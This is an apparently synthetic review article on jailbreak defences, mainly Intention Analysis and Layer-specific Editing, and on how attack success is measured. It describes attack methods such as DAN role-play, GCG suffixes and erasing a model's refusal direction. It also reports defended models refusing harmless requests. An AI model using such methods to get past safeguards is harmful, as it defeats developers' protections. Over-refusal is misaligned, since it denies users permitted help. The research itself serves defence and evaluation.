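# Intention analysis and layer-specific editing as defences against jailbreaks

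## Jailbreaks, defences and how they are measured

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a large language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. After this training, chat models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, such as those for help with crimes or weapons, but they often comply when the same request is disguised. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defences in a survey of the field.

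Intention Analysis (IA) and Layer-specific Editing (LED), both from 2024, are two defences against jailbreaks. IA asks the model to state what the user wants before answering, without changing the model itself. LED changes the weights of a few internal layers so that the model still refuses when attacked.

### How a jailbreak hides a request

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, the paper that introduced IA, describe a common pattern: the harmful question sits inside an elaborate and seemingly inoffensive scenario, and the model attends to the scenario at the expense of the question. Other attacks dispense with the story and add a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. The main tests of IA and LED draw on seven attacks:

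- DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which people wrote by hand and shared in online communities, tell the model to play a character without rules.
- SAP200 is a semi-automatically written set of role-play prompts, 200 on each of eight sensitive topics.
- DeepInception places the request in a story within a story, so that fictional characters deliver the harmful content.
- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a short suffix, usually gibberish, and keeps swapping its tokens for ones that make a compliant answer more likely.
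- AutoDAN breeds readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, keeping and recombining the ones that work best.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
- GPTFuzzer starts from hand-written jailbreak templates and has a language model vary them.

The attacks differ in the access they need. Anyone with a chat window can paste in a DAN prompt. GCG needs the model's weights, because it computes how each token of the suffix affects the answer. However, an attacker can find a suffix on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

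### Hidden states and the refusal direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, such as the 32 in Llama2-7B. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is called the token's hidden state at that layer.

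Each layer adds two things to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from the token itself and from earlier ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, which gives

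$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The hidden state is therefore a running sum, and what an early layer adds to it can reach the last layer. After that layer, a matrix $W_U$ (the "unembedding") converts the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

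Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply $W_U$ early. For the hidden state $h_l$ at layer $l$, the reading is

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_l),$$

a probability for each word if the model had to commit itself at that point. The technique goes by the name of logit lens. In an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a model reads a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the hidden state at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. With a jailbreak prompt the interesting words are the openings of a refusal and of a compliant answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, the paper that introduced LED, imagine a layer that scores "Sorry" at 0.6 and "Sure" at 0.4 although the model goes on to say "Sure". LED relies on readings of this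 sort.

Logit-lens results need some caution. Training fits the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the last layer only, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the results can be poorly calibrated at other layers, especially early ones; its own analysis covers only the last ten. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes a refinement called the tuned lens, which applies a small learned correction at each layer before the matrix. Neither version shows how the model uses the information. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highest at layer 10. Testing what affects the output requires an intervention, such as altering a hidden state or removing a layer and observing how the output changes.

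The best-known intervention of this kind concerns refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and ran them through 13 open chat models. At a given layer and token position they averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They repeated this across layers and positions, and chose as the refusal direction the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. When they added it to the hidden states of harmless requests, the models refused those too. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. When they erased the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

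Later work found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In the model Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. A defence that simply increases refusal will therefore tend to make the model refuse more harmless requests too.

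*Minionese* (2026) reviews a finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions in a model's hidden states. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the hidden states still encode the request as harmful. This matters for IA and LED because both try to use that information to make the model refuse.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act on the prompt, the weights, the hidden states or the output. This choice largely determines who can use the defence and how much compute it takes to run.

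Prompt-level defences need no access to the model's internals. Some add a safety prompt, which tells or shows the model how to behave. Self-Reminder, for instance, surrounds the user's request with an instruction to answer responsibly. IA is also a prompt-level defence, as is SmoothLLM, which sends the model several randomly altered copies of the prompt on the theory that small changes break a carefully tuned attack.

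Defences that change a model's weights require training data, computing time and access to the weights, but they don't slow the finished model. Fine-tuning defences train the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Layer-specific editing (LED) changes only the weights in selected layers.

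Some defences monitor or adjust a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. Mia and colleagues note that these are often specific to one architecture and transfer poorly to others. Output defences check the model's reply, usually with a second model such as Llama Guard, which is trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They work with any chatbot, but blocking a reply can't undo actions the model has already taken on the user's behalf, such as sending an email or changing a file.

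### Attack success rate depends on the judge

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer; lower is safer. Testers generally start from a public list of harmful requests, such as AdvBench or HarmBench, apply an attack to each one and look at the replies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make explicit that somebody or something must then decide which replies count. For $n$ requests $P_i$ with replies $R_i$,

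$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i),$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple search for fixed phrases.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the model replies that entering without permission is illegal but then gives complete instructions. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would count this as a refusal if "illegal" is on its list, while a classifier that compares the whole reply with the request would count it as a successful attack. If every reply in a test took this form, the attack success rate (ASR) would be 0% with the first judge and 100% with the second.

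For most of their attack sets, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained none of 27 strings, among them "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!". IA's instruction covers ethics and legality, so its replies may well contain such words even when they don't refuse, and the attack would then be counted as a failure. For the DAN prompts, the team used GPT-3.5 to rate replies on a five-step scale from very harmful to not harmful at all, and checked its ratings against two human annotators. With the threshold for harm set at "moderately harmful", agreement averaged 96%. The DAN figures for IA are therefore more trustworthy than the rest.

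Phrase matching can also overcount successful attacks, because it counts gibberish without an apology as a success. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported two scores, one based on refusal phrases and one from Llama Guard 2.

Classifiers also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies, which four models had given under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did little better than chance. The sample was difficult because it contained only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result is little evidence of accuracy on plain refusals. The study does show that false alarms can make an attack look more successful than it is. Best-of-N, which tries many variants of a prompt and keeps the most promising reply, had the highest ASR in one comparison, but the lowest once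 the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that were actually harmful. This correction removes only false alarms. It would not catch harmful replies that a judge missed, such as the burglary answer above, which the phrase-matching judge did not flag.

A judge's errors can even make two equally safe systems look different. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge catches a share TPR of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected result is

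$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true ASR, $\alpha = 0.5$, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured ASR is 0.46. On the other, it catches 90% and flags 30%, so the measured ASR is 0.60. A defence changes how a model writes, so judge errors can also distort a comparison of ASR with and without the defence.

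The number of tries matters as much as the judge. A prompt that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 attempts with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 published requests and, without using a jailbreak, sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a setting that makes its output highly random. They got an ASR of 0.83 when they counted a request as a success if any of its 50 replies qualified. Some of the requests were barely harmful; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing the judge, the list of requests and the number of tries.

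### Three costs of a defence

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a defence also needs measuring by what it takes away.

The most commonly reported side effect is lower answer quality. AlpacaEval has 805 general questions; a strong language model compares each answer with that of an older reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons won. MT-Bench tests the model on two-turn conversations, and a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The IA paper adds MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true statements over popular falsehoods. The LED paper adds Just-Eval, which rates answers on qualities such as clarity and depth.

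None of these sets specialises in harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer, which an overcautious model may refuse. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. XSTest measures it with 250 harmless prompts, many of them worded to resemble dangerous ones, and includes 200 harmful prompts as a check. OR-Bench is a similar but much larger, machine-generated collection. In tests by Mia and colleagues on XSTest, two defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, brought the ASR to 0% on both models tried, but both also refused every harmless prompt.

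Added time is the easiest drawback of a defence to measure, in seconds per answer, and it varies widely. On the model Qwen3.5-4B, Mia and colleagues recorded an average of 72 seconds without a defence, in a set-up where the model could also use tools, and 825 seconds with SmoothLLM. Very strict defences look fast in such comparisons, partly because a refusal takes less time to write than an answer.

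### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is prepared without regard to the defence under test. Examples are a fixed file of DAN prompts and a GCG suffix optimised on an undefended model and then used against a defended one, which is how Zhang and colleagues used GCG against IA. An adaptive attack targets the defended system itself. The attacker knows how the defence works, tries prompts against it and revises them based on the responses.

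Let $\mathrm{ASR}(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ with the defence in place. Worst-case robustness depends on the highest success rate an attacker could reach, $\max_a \mathrm{ASR}(a)$. A static test measures $\mathrm{ASR}(a_0)$ for an attack $a_0$ fixed in advance. This can be anywhere below the maximum, and tends to be far below it if the developers built the defence with $a_0$ in mind. Testers can look for the maximum only by searching over attacks with the defence switched on. A static test is still useful for measuring how well the defence handles jailbreaks already in circulation.

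Even an adaptive search gives only a lower bound on how often a defence can be broken, because a low success rate may mean that the attacker gave up too soon. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that an off-the-shelf run of GCG with little computing power is not an adequate test. It assumes an attacker who knows the defence's design and has ample computing power, the usual assumption in computer security, and it includes human attackers, who still often beat the automated methods. These attacks broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero.

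## Intention Analysis: asking the model what the user wants before it answers

Zhang and colleagues released Intention Analysis (IA) in January 2024. They assume that a model distracted by a jailbreak's story can still recognise the harmful question if it first has to state the user's intention. The idea comes from research on dialogue systems, which since around 1980 had treated identifying a speaker's intention as a step before choosing a reply.

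### Two instructions and two replies

A chat model normally receives a system prompt $P_{sys}$, written by the developer, followed by the user's message $P_{usr}$, and produces a reply

$$R = \mathrm{LLM}(P_{sys}, P_{usr}).$$

IA replaces this single exchange with two. In stage 1, the defence places an instruction $I_{rec}$ in front of the user's message. The instruction asks for the essential intention behind the query, "with a focus on safety, ethics, and legality", and tells the model not to answer the query yet. It also requires the reply to open with the words "The essential intention of the query is". With $\oplus$ for joining two texts end to end, the stage 1 reply is

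$$R_{st1} = \mathrm{LLM}(P_{sys},\; I_{rec} \oplus P_{usr}).$$

Zhang and colleagues fixed the opening phrase because generative models sometimes make things up when classifying, and a set beginning leaves the model little room to write anything except the intention. The phrase also conflicts with jailbreaks that dictate their own opening. DAN prompts, for example, often require the model to label its reply as coming from the character it is supposed to play.

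In stage 2 the whole first exchange stays in the conversation, and the defence adds a second instruction $I_{ct}$. It tells the model that, knowing the intention, it should now answer the original query directly and "strictly adhere to your own security restrictions". The final answer is

$$R_{st2} = \mathrm{LLM}(P_{sys},\; I_{rec} \oplus P_{usr},\; R_{st1},\; I_{ct}).$$

Neither instruction lists any safety rules. The team found that spelling out a safety policy made the model slower and brought little benefit, so IA relies on whatever the model learned about safety in training. IA also keeps the full jailbreak prompt in the model's input in both stages.

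A chatbot that uses IA should show the user only the stage 2 reply, $R_{st2}$, because the stage 1 reply can contain harmful text. In an example from *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model's stage 1 reply named the intention behind a request for anti-vaccination propaganda and then included the propaganda itself. The model refused only in stage 2.

### One request followed through both stages

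One prompt from SAP200, the set of role-play attacks, casts the model as a con artist setting up a fake charity for an animal shelter. It asks for a message that avoids words such as "fraud" and tells accomplices how to win donations. Without a defence, Vicuna-7B writes the message.

With IA, the model's stage 1 reply states that the intention is to generate text promoting fraud for financial gain. The reply also goes beyond the instruction by declining the request on ethical grounds and offering to help with a genuine fundraising campaign instead. The stage 2 reply repeats the refusal and the offer in much the same words.

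This was an easy case because the last sentence of the attack prompt openly describes the aim of making a language model produce fraudulent content. Vicuna-7B had to find that sentence in a long text but didn't have to infer the intention, and its statement of the intention copies the sentence almost word for word.

The early refusal may matter as much as the analysis. By the time stage 2 begins, the model has already refused once, and another refusal is the most natural continuation of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues print two more Vicuna-7B conversations, one about a bank robbery and one about a racist fake news story, and the model also refuses during stage 1 in both.

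### Results on eight models

The original tests used eight models that were current in 2023 and early 2024, from ChatGLM-6B to GPT-3.5. Vicuna and MPT-30B-Chat had learned only from example conversations. Most of the others had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of replies to train a model further. Developers commonly use RLHF to teach refusals.

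The DAN set combined 24 jailbreaks from online communities with 65 forbidden questions, giving 1,560 prompts. SAP200 had 1,600 prompts, and the GCG test used 100 harmful requests. The fourth attack was DeepInception. The fifth, AutoDAN, was available only for the five smallest open models. All models ran at temperature zero, so they picked the most likely token each time.

The table gives each model's average ASR in per cent. It includes two prompting defences besides Self-Reminder. In-context defence (ICD) puts an example refusal into the prompt, and Input Check first asks the model whether the query is harmful.

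| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | ICD | Input Check | IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 34.0 | 2.92 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.5 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 10.1 | 0.03 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 13.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.60 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0 | 48.0 | 32.4 | 48.6 | 2.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1 | 49.8 | 53.0 | 42.8 | 1.11 |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 70.0 | 51.3 | 45.6 | 14.3 | 8.34 |
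| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 60.0 | 5.40 | 29.2 | 8.06 | 3.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.96 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 0.16 |

Zhang and colleagues put the average reduction at 48.2 percentage points in the abstract of the final version, published in January 2025 at the computational linguistics conference COLING. They also note that Vicuna-7B with IA had a lower ASR than GPT-3.5 without it. This still holds on the four attacks that both models faced, where their average ASRs are 0.93% and 3.96% respectively.

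IA's lead over other prompting defences comes almost entirely from the models with weaker safety training. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ICD and IA both cut the success rate of four of the five attacks to 0%, and on the fifth, DAN, they differed by about five replies in 1,560. The gap was large on the Vicuna models, especially against AutoDAN. With IA, AutoDAN succeeded 10.5% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 3.5% against Vicuna-13B. With every other defence in the main comparison, it succeeded at least 83% of the time.

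Other defences did better than IA in a few individual results. On MPT-30B-Chat, IA let through 19.2% of the SAP200 prompts, while Input Check let through 9.4%. On ChatGLM-6B, IA let through 6.1% of the same prompts and ICD 2.8%. On DeepSeek-67B-Chat, IA let through 7.6% of the DeepInception prompts and Self-Reminder 3.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested IA on GPT-3.5 with harmful requests in ten languages and with requests written in cipher. It reduced harmful replies to both kinds of request, including those in Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They did not run these tests on the small models, which produced too many meaningless replies. Adding Self-Reminder to IA helped little on Vicuna-7B, lowering the average success rate of four attacks from 0.93% to 0.78% while raising the time per reply from 17.3 to 25.5 seconds.

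### A version with a single reply

Two replies take longer than one, so the team also wrote a one-pass prompt that has the model identify the intention, consider whether that intention breaks ethical, legal or safety guidelines, and then respond. The prompt includes a note that the model need not explain the intention, so any analysis can stay inside the network.

ASR on SAP200, in per cent, was as follows:

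| Model | No defence | One-pass IA | Two-stage IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73.4 | 5.50 | 0.31 |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.4 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 45.8 | 39.0 | 6.12 |

The one-pass version averaged 12.6 seconds per reply, slightly less than the undefended models at 13.2, and the two-stage version averaged 19.5. The second reply added no protection on Vicuna-13B, but nearly all the protection on ChatGLM-6B depended on it.

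Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to ChatGLM-6B being a less powerful model. That may be right, but Self-Reminder, which also uses only one reply, lowered the model's ASR on SAP200 to 3.1%. Something particular to the one-pass IA prompt therefore failed here. On the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested, the one-pass version of IA was again the weaker of the two against every attack.

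### The price in helpfulness and time

According to the abstract, IA makes models safer "without compromising their helpfulness" because it involves no training and so avoids the trade-off that training brings. The paper's own results only partly support this. Each cell below gives the result without IA, then with it.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
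| ChatGLM-6B | 28.7 → 25.3 | 40.1 → 39.3 | 14.3 → 19.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 57.5 → 57.6 | 48.3 → 47.2 | 16.0 → 19.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 78.8 → 69.6 | 61.5 → 60.1 | 7.4 → 10.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 66.2 → 63.8 | 46.0 → 45.0 | 10.2 → 17.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.4 → 73.5 | 49.8 → 48.3 | 15.1 → 22.1 |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 72.1 → 70.7 | 51.2 → 49.7 | 141.5 → 223.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 86.4 → 78.6 | 71.1 → 70.5 | 168.0 → 198.0 |
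| GPT-3.5 | 80.3 → 76.6 | – | 6.1 → 8.3 |

On AlpacaEval's 805 questions, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small changes on Vicuna and MPT-30B-Chat could easily be noise. The falls of 9.2 points on Llama3-8B-Instruct and 7.8 on DeepSeek-67B-Chat are too large to be noise. These two models and GPT-3.5 started with the highest win rates and lost the most. This is unwelcome because people would want to deploy the strong models, and two of the three already had fairly low ASRs without IA.

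MMLU accuracy fell on all seven models tested, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores rose on all five models tested on it, by as much as 5.1 points on Vicuna-7B under the stricter of the two scoring rules. A prompt that makes the model more cautious may well help with questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods.

The team also compared Vicuna-7B plus IA with Llama2-7B-Chat, a same-sized model with thorough safety training. The two were about equally safe, and Vicuna-7B plus IA had a higher AlpacaEval win rate (63.8% against 57.5%). But Vicuna-7B was more helpful even without IA, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting reduces helpfulness less than safety training does.

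IA added 18% to 70% to the time per reply, far less than SmoothLLM, which took 102.7 seconds on Vicuna-7B. These times come from attack prompts, which a defended model mostly answers with a short refusal.

None of the main tests used an over-refusal benchmark, though the team did examine replies to harmful requests. ChatGPT rated the helpfulness of Vicuna-7B's replies to DAN prompts at 8.75 with IA and 5.66 without, and a manual check found that most of the models nearly always explained their refusals and offered a constructive suggestion. These results don't show how often IA makes a model refuse harmless requests. On a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mia and colleagues found that IA raised the over-refusal rate on XSTest from 8.0% to 32.4%.

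Later tests of ordinary ability have also been less kind to IA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, a study by a different team, ran 11 defences on open models of up to about 16 billion parameters. Three of their benchmarks are relevant here. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems that take several steps, IFEval checks by program whether a reply follows instructions about its form, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy in per cent, without and with IA, was:

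| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU-Pro, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 → 62 | 75 → 43 | 48 → 11 |
| Qwen2-7B | 80 → 30 | 54 → 31 | 56 → 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 → 1 | 51 → 34 | 26 → 11 |

MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the scores with IA are about what guessing would give. The answers more likely came in a form the scoring program did not expect, since asking a model to state the user's intention is unlikely to destroy its ability to do mathematics. In stage 2, the model is told to respond normally to a question that is now several hundred words back, and it could overlook an instruction such as "end with the letter of your choice". The IFEval results are consistent with this explanation. Such a failure would still matter for an application that depends on a fixed output format.

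*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) reports a much smaller loss. With the models prompted to reason step by step, IA lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and did not lower it on GPT-4.1-mini. The loss on mathematics evidently depends on how the question is asked, and it may be negligible on the strongest of these models.

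IA also shortens answers to harmless requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues counted all the tokens that six models generated for everyday queries from the Open Assistant collection. IA produces two replies per query instead of one, yet the total fell on four of the six models. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite it dropped from 454 tokens to 237, so users must have received much shorter answers, or refusals. The models' input grew seven- to twelvefold, which matters to anyone who pays by the token.

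Analysing the intention is probably not what makes the answers worse. *Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis* (Yin and Carenini, 2025) describes a separate method, also abbreviated IA, that has nothing to do with safety. The method starts the model's reply with the sentence "Let's analyze the intent of the question and then answer." On Llama3-8B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 56.8% to 61.1%, compared with 60.4% for the prompt to think step by step.

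The jailbreak study tested the same model, whose MMLU accuracy rose by 1.6 points with Yin and Carenini's sentence and fell by 1.4 with the jailbreak defence. The two teams ran MMLU differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the losses come from the safety wording, the two-stage format, or both. Yeo and colleagues blame the repeated safety reminders for the over-refusal they observed. One of their test questions asks how to "smash" an exam, meaning to do well in it, and models with the older defences either refused or treated the user as planning to cheat.

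### Whether the stated intention does the work

If IA works as its name suggests, the model should identify the user's intention correctly, and its final answer should depend on it. The evidence for both is mixed.

Zhang and colleagues report that Vicuna-13B, MPT-30B-Chat and DeepSeek-67B-Chat recognised the intention in nearly 100% of cases. They counted a case as a success if the stage 1 reply began with the set phrase. They say that these replies went on to name the right intention, but they give no figures. Taken literally, the test measures whether the model followed a formatting instruction. It also counts outright refusals without the phrase as failures, even though refusing is safe. Llama2-7B-Chat scored lower because it often refused this way in stage 1, and the team left Llama3-8B-Instruct out of this analysis because it did so nearly every time.

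Sometimes the model follows the attack while analysing the user's intent. In one failure the team reproduce, Vicuna-7B responded to the stage 1 instruction by speaking as DAN and describing how DAN would comply, before declining. Yeo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in newer models, whose descriptions of the user's intentions often missed the hidden harm and whose replies took on the tone of the attack.

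Recognising the user's intention correctly does not guarantee a safe answer. MPT-30B-Chat passed the recognition test on SAP200 almost every time but still gave harmful final answers to 19.3% of the prompts, compared with 0.3% for Vicuna-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in how much safety training the models had. That can't fully explain it, since neither model had been through RLHF.

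A model can also answer safely after misidentifying the user's intention. One SAP200 prompt is a request for help clearing a neighbourhood of its residents by any means necessary. ChatGLM-6B's analysis described it as a request for guidance on a demolition that would protect the residents' safety and well-being, which is nearly the opposite, but the model still refused in stage 2.

The team tested this systematically on DAN prompts by replacing a growing share of the intentions that the models had written in stage 1, either with a placeholder such as "[secret]" or with random tokens from the vocabulary. ASR rose as the share of correct intentions fell, but it stayed below 10% even when every intention was masked or random. Without a defence, the five models with the weakest protection had ASRs of 29% to 60% on these prompts. Most of the reduction therefore did not depend on the content of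 the intention, and a correct intention contributed the last few points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the format of the dialogue. They cite research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. That research found that replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones reduces performance only slightly, as long as the layout stays the same. The parallel is loose, because those experiments supplied several pairs of inputs and labels, and the model could infer from the layout what kind of task to perform. IA supplies no worked examples, only an earlier turn of the same conversation. Zhang and colleagues leave it to others to explain how a sequence format could have this effect.

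A simpler possible explanation is that IA is mainly a forceful safety prompt, given once before the jailbreak and once after it. After the intention is masked, the conversation still contains an instruction that mentions safety, ethics and legality, and still ends with one that tells the model to keep to its security restrictions. If the masking removed only the words naming the intention, it also left in the refusals that models tend to add in stage 1.

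The one-pass results on Vicuna-13B fit that reading, since a prompt that doesn't require the model to write down the intention did as well as the full method. The results for other defences fit it less well. Self-Reminder and Input Check also direct the model's attention to safety, yet on Vicuna-7B they left the ASR on SAP200 at 33.8% and 58.1%, compared with 5.5% for one-pass IA, so safety wording alone, at least in those forms, is not enough. Placement may matter, since the tested version of Self-Reminder goes in the system prompt, far from the end of the jailbreak, whereas IA's second instruction comes immediately before the model's answer.

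The original study never separates the effect of analysing intention from that of the safety reminders. The team did try two other sets of IA instructions, worded and structured differently, and the results changed only modestly. On Vicuna-7B, ASR on SAP200 was 2.9% and 5.1% with the new wordings and 0.3% with the original, compared with 73.4% without a defence. The team concludes that the protection comes from intention analysis itself rather than the particular wording. The experiment does show that the exact words matter little. But distinguishing analysis from safety reminders would require a version that asks for the intention without mentioning safety, and another that keeps both reminders but asks for something irrelevant in between, such as a summary of the prompt's grammar.

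Yeo and colleagues provide the best evidence that a stated intention has an effect of its own. They fine-tuned models to write out the intention behind adversarial prompts, then gave those intentions as extra context to models without any defence. They tested this on PAIR prompts that had already drawn the most harmful possible reply from the undefended model. With the intention added, far fewer of the attacks worked on Llama-3.1-8B and almost none worked on GPT-4.1-mini. The intentions made little difference on Qwen-2.5-7B, which the researchers attribute to that model's weaker safety training. So a good description of what the user wants can be enough to trigger a refusal, if the model already tends to refuse such requests when it recognises them.

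#### Attention to the jailbreak prompt

The team's own account of the mechanism is that IA draws the model's attention away from the jailbreak. When a transformer processes a token $i$, each attention head gives every earlier token $j$, and token $i$ itself, a weight $a_{ij}$ that governs how much information flows from it, with

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1.$$

For Vicuna-13B on the DAN prompts, Zhang and colleagues took the highest weight on each part of the input, such as the jailbreak text or the harmful question, and averaged it over the prompts. In both stages of IA, the weight on the jailbreak text was much lower than with the bare prompt, and it was lower at every layer. The weight on the user's intention went up.

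These measurements are consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. Because the attention weights must add up to one, any text added to the input competes with the jailbreak for attention, regardless of its content. A comparison with neutral filler of the same length would show how much of the drop is due to the analysis. As with logit-lens readings, finding a pattern inside the network does not prove that it causes the refusal.

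#### Borrowing another model's analysis

The two Vicuna models also exchanged analyses, so that one model wrote the intention and the other gave the final answer. ASR in per cent was:

| Model that answers | Model that states the intention | DAN | SAP200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | none | 44.3 | 67.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 2.89 | 0.31 |
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | 1.93 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna-13B | none | 54.7 | 65.4 |
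| Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-7B | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B | 0.64 | 1.12 |

Which model did the analysis made hardly any difference. Zhang and colleagues infer that the 7B model is good enough at the task, and that an operator could save computing power by using a small model to analyse queries for a larger one. But the result is equally consistent with the quality of the analysis hardly mattering. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it used two closely related models that both do the task easily.

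### Weaknesses in the measurements

For every attack except DAN, the original ASRs come from the search for refusal phrases, which can misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer mentions ethics or legality. IA may make such answers more common, because the stage 1 discussion of both subjects is still in the conversation when the model writes its final answer.

Models can warn against a harmful request and then help with it anyway. In the paper's bank-robbery example, Vicuna-7B without a defence warns that robbing a bank is illegal and then gives general advice on planning a robbery. The example comes from the DAN set, where the judge read the whole reply. The rule applied to the other attacks would have counted this reply as a refusal.

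The DAN results are reassuring on this point, since the better judge recorded a fall from 48.4% to 3.4% on Vicuna-7B and from 60.0% to 0.9% on Vicuna-13B. The human check of that judge offers some further support. Two annotators read 200 replies produced with IA, and the team calculated how often the judge would agree with them under different thresholds for harm. Under the loosest threshold, which counts every reply as harmful, agreement was 3%, so the annotators found about 3% of the replies harmful.

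Independent tests with stricter judges confirm some of the original study's findings about IA. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and counted only a 10 as a successful attack. Without a defence, DeepInception succeeded 49% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 63% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 86% on GPT-4.1-mini. With IA it never succeeded on any of them, and the average scores were 1.0 to 1.2, so few replies can have been even partly harmful. Phrase matching therefore doesn't explain IA's near-perfect record against DeepInception in the original study. IA's effectiveness against AutoDAN is less certain, because Chen and colleagues found that the attack still got past two-stage IA about one time in ten on newer models.

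The GCG results have a different weakness. The team optimised a single suffix for 500 steps on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B without the defence, then reused it in every test. The suffix had no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat or Llama3-8B-Instruct even without IA, so the 0% attack success rate with IA on those models is not evidence that the defence works. On the Vicuna models, the suffix worked 83% and 87% of the time without IA and never with it. But GCG tunes a suffix to the exact text around it, and IA changes that text. An attacker who knew about the defence would run the optimisation with both of IA's instructions in place.

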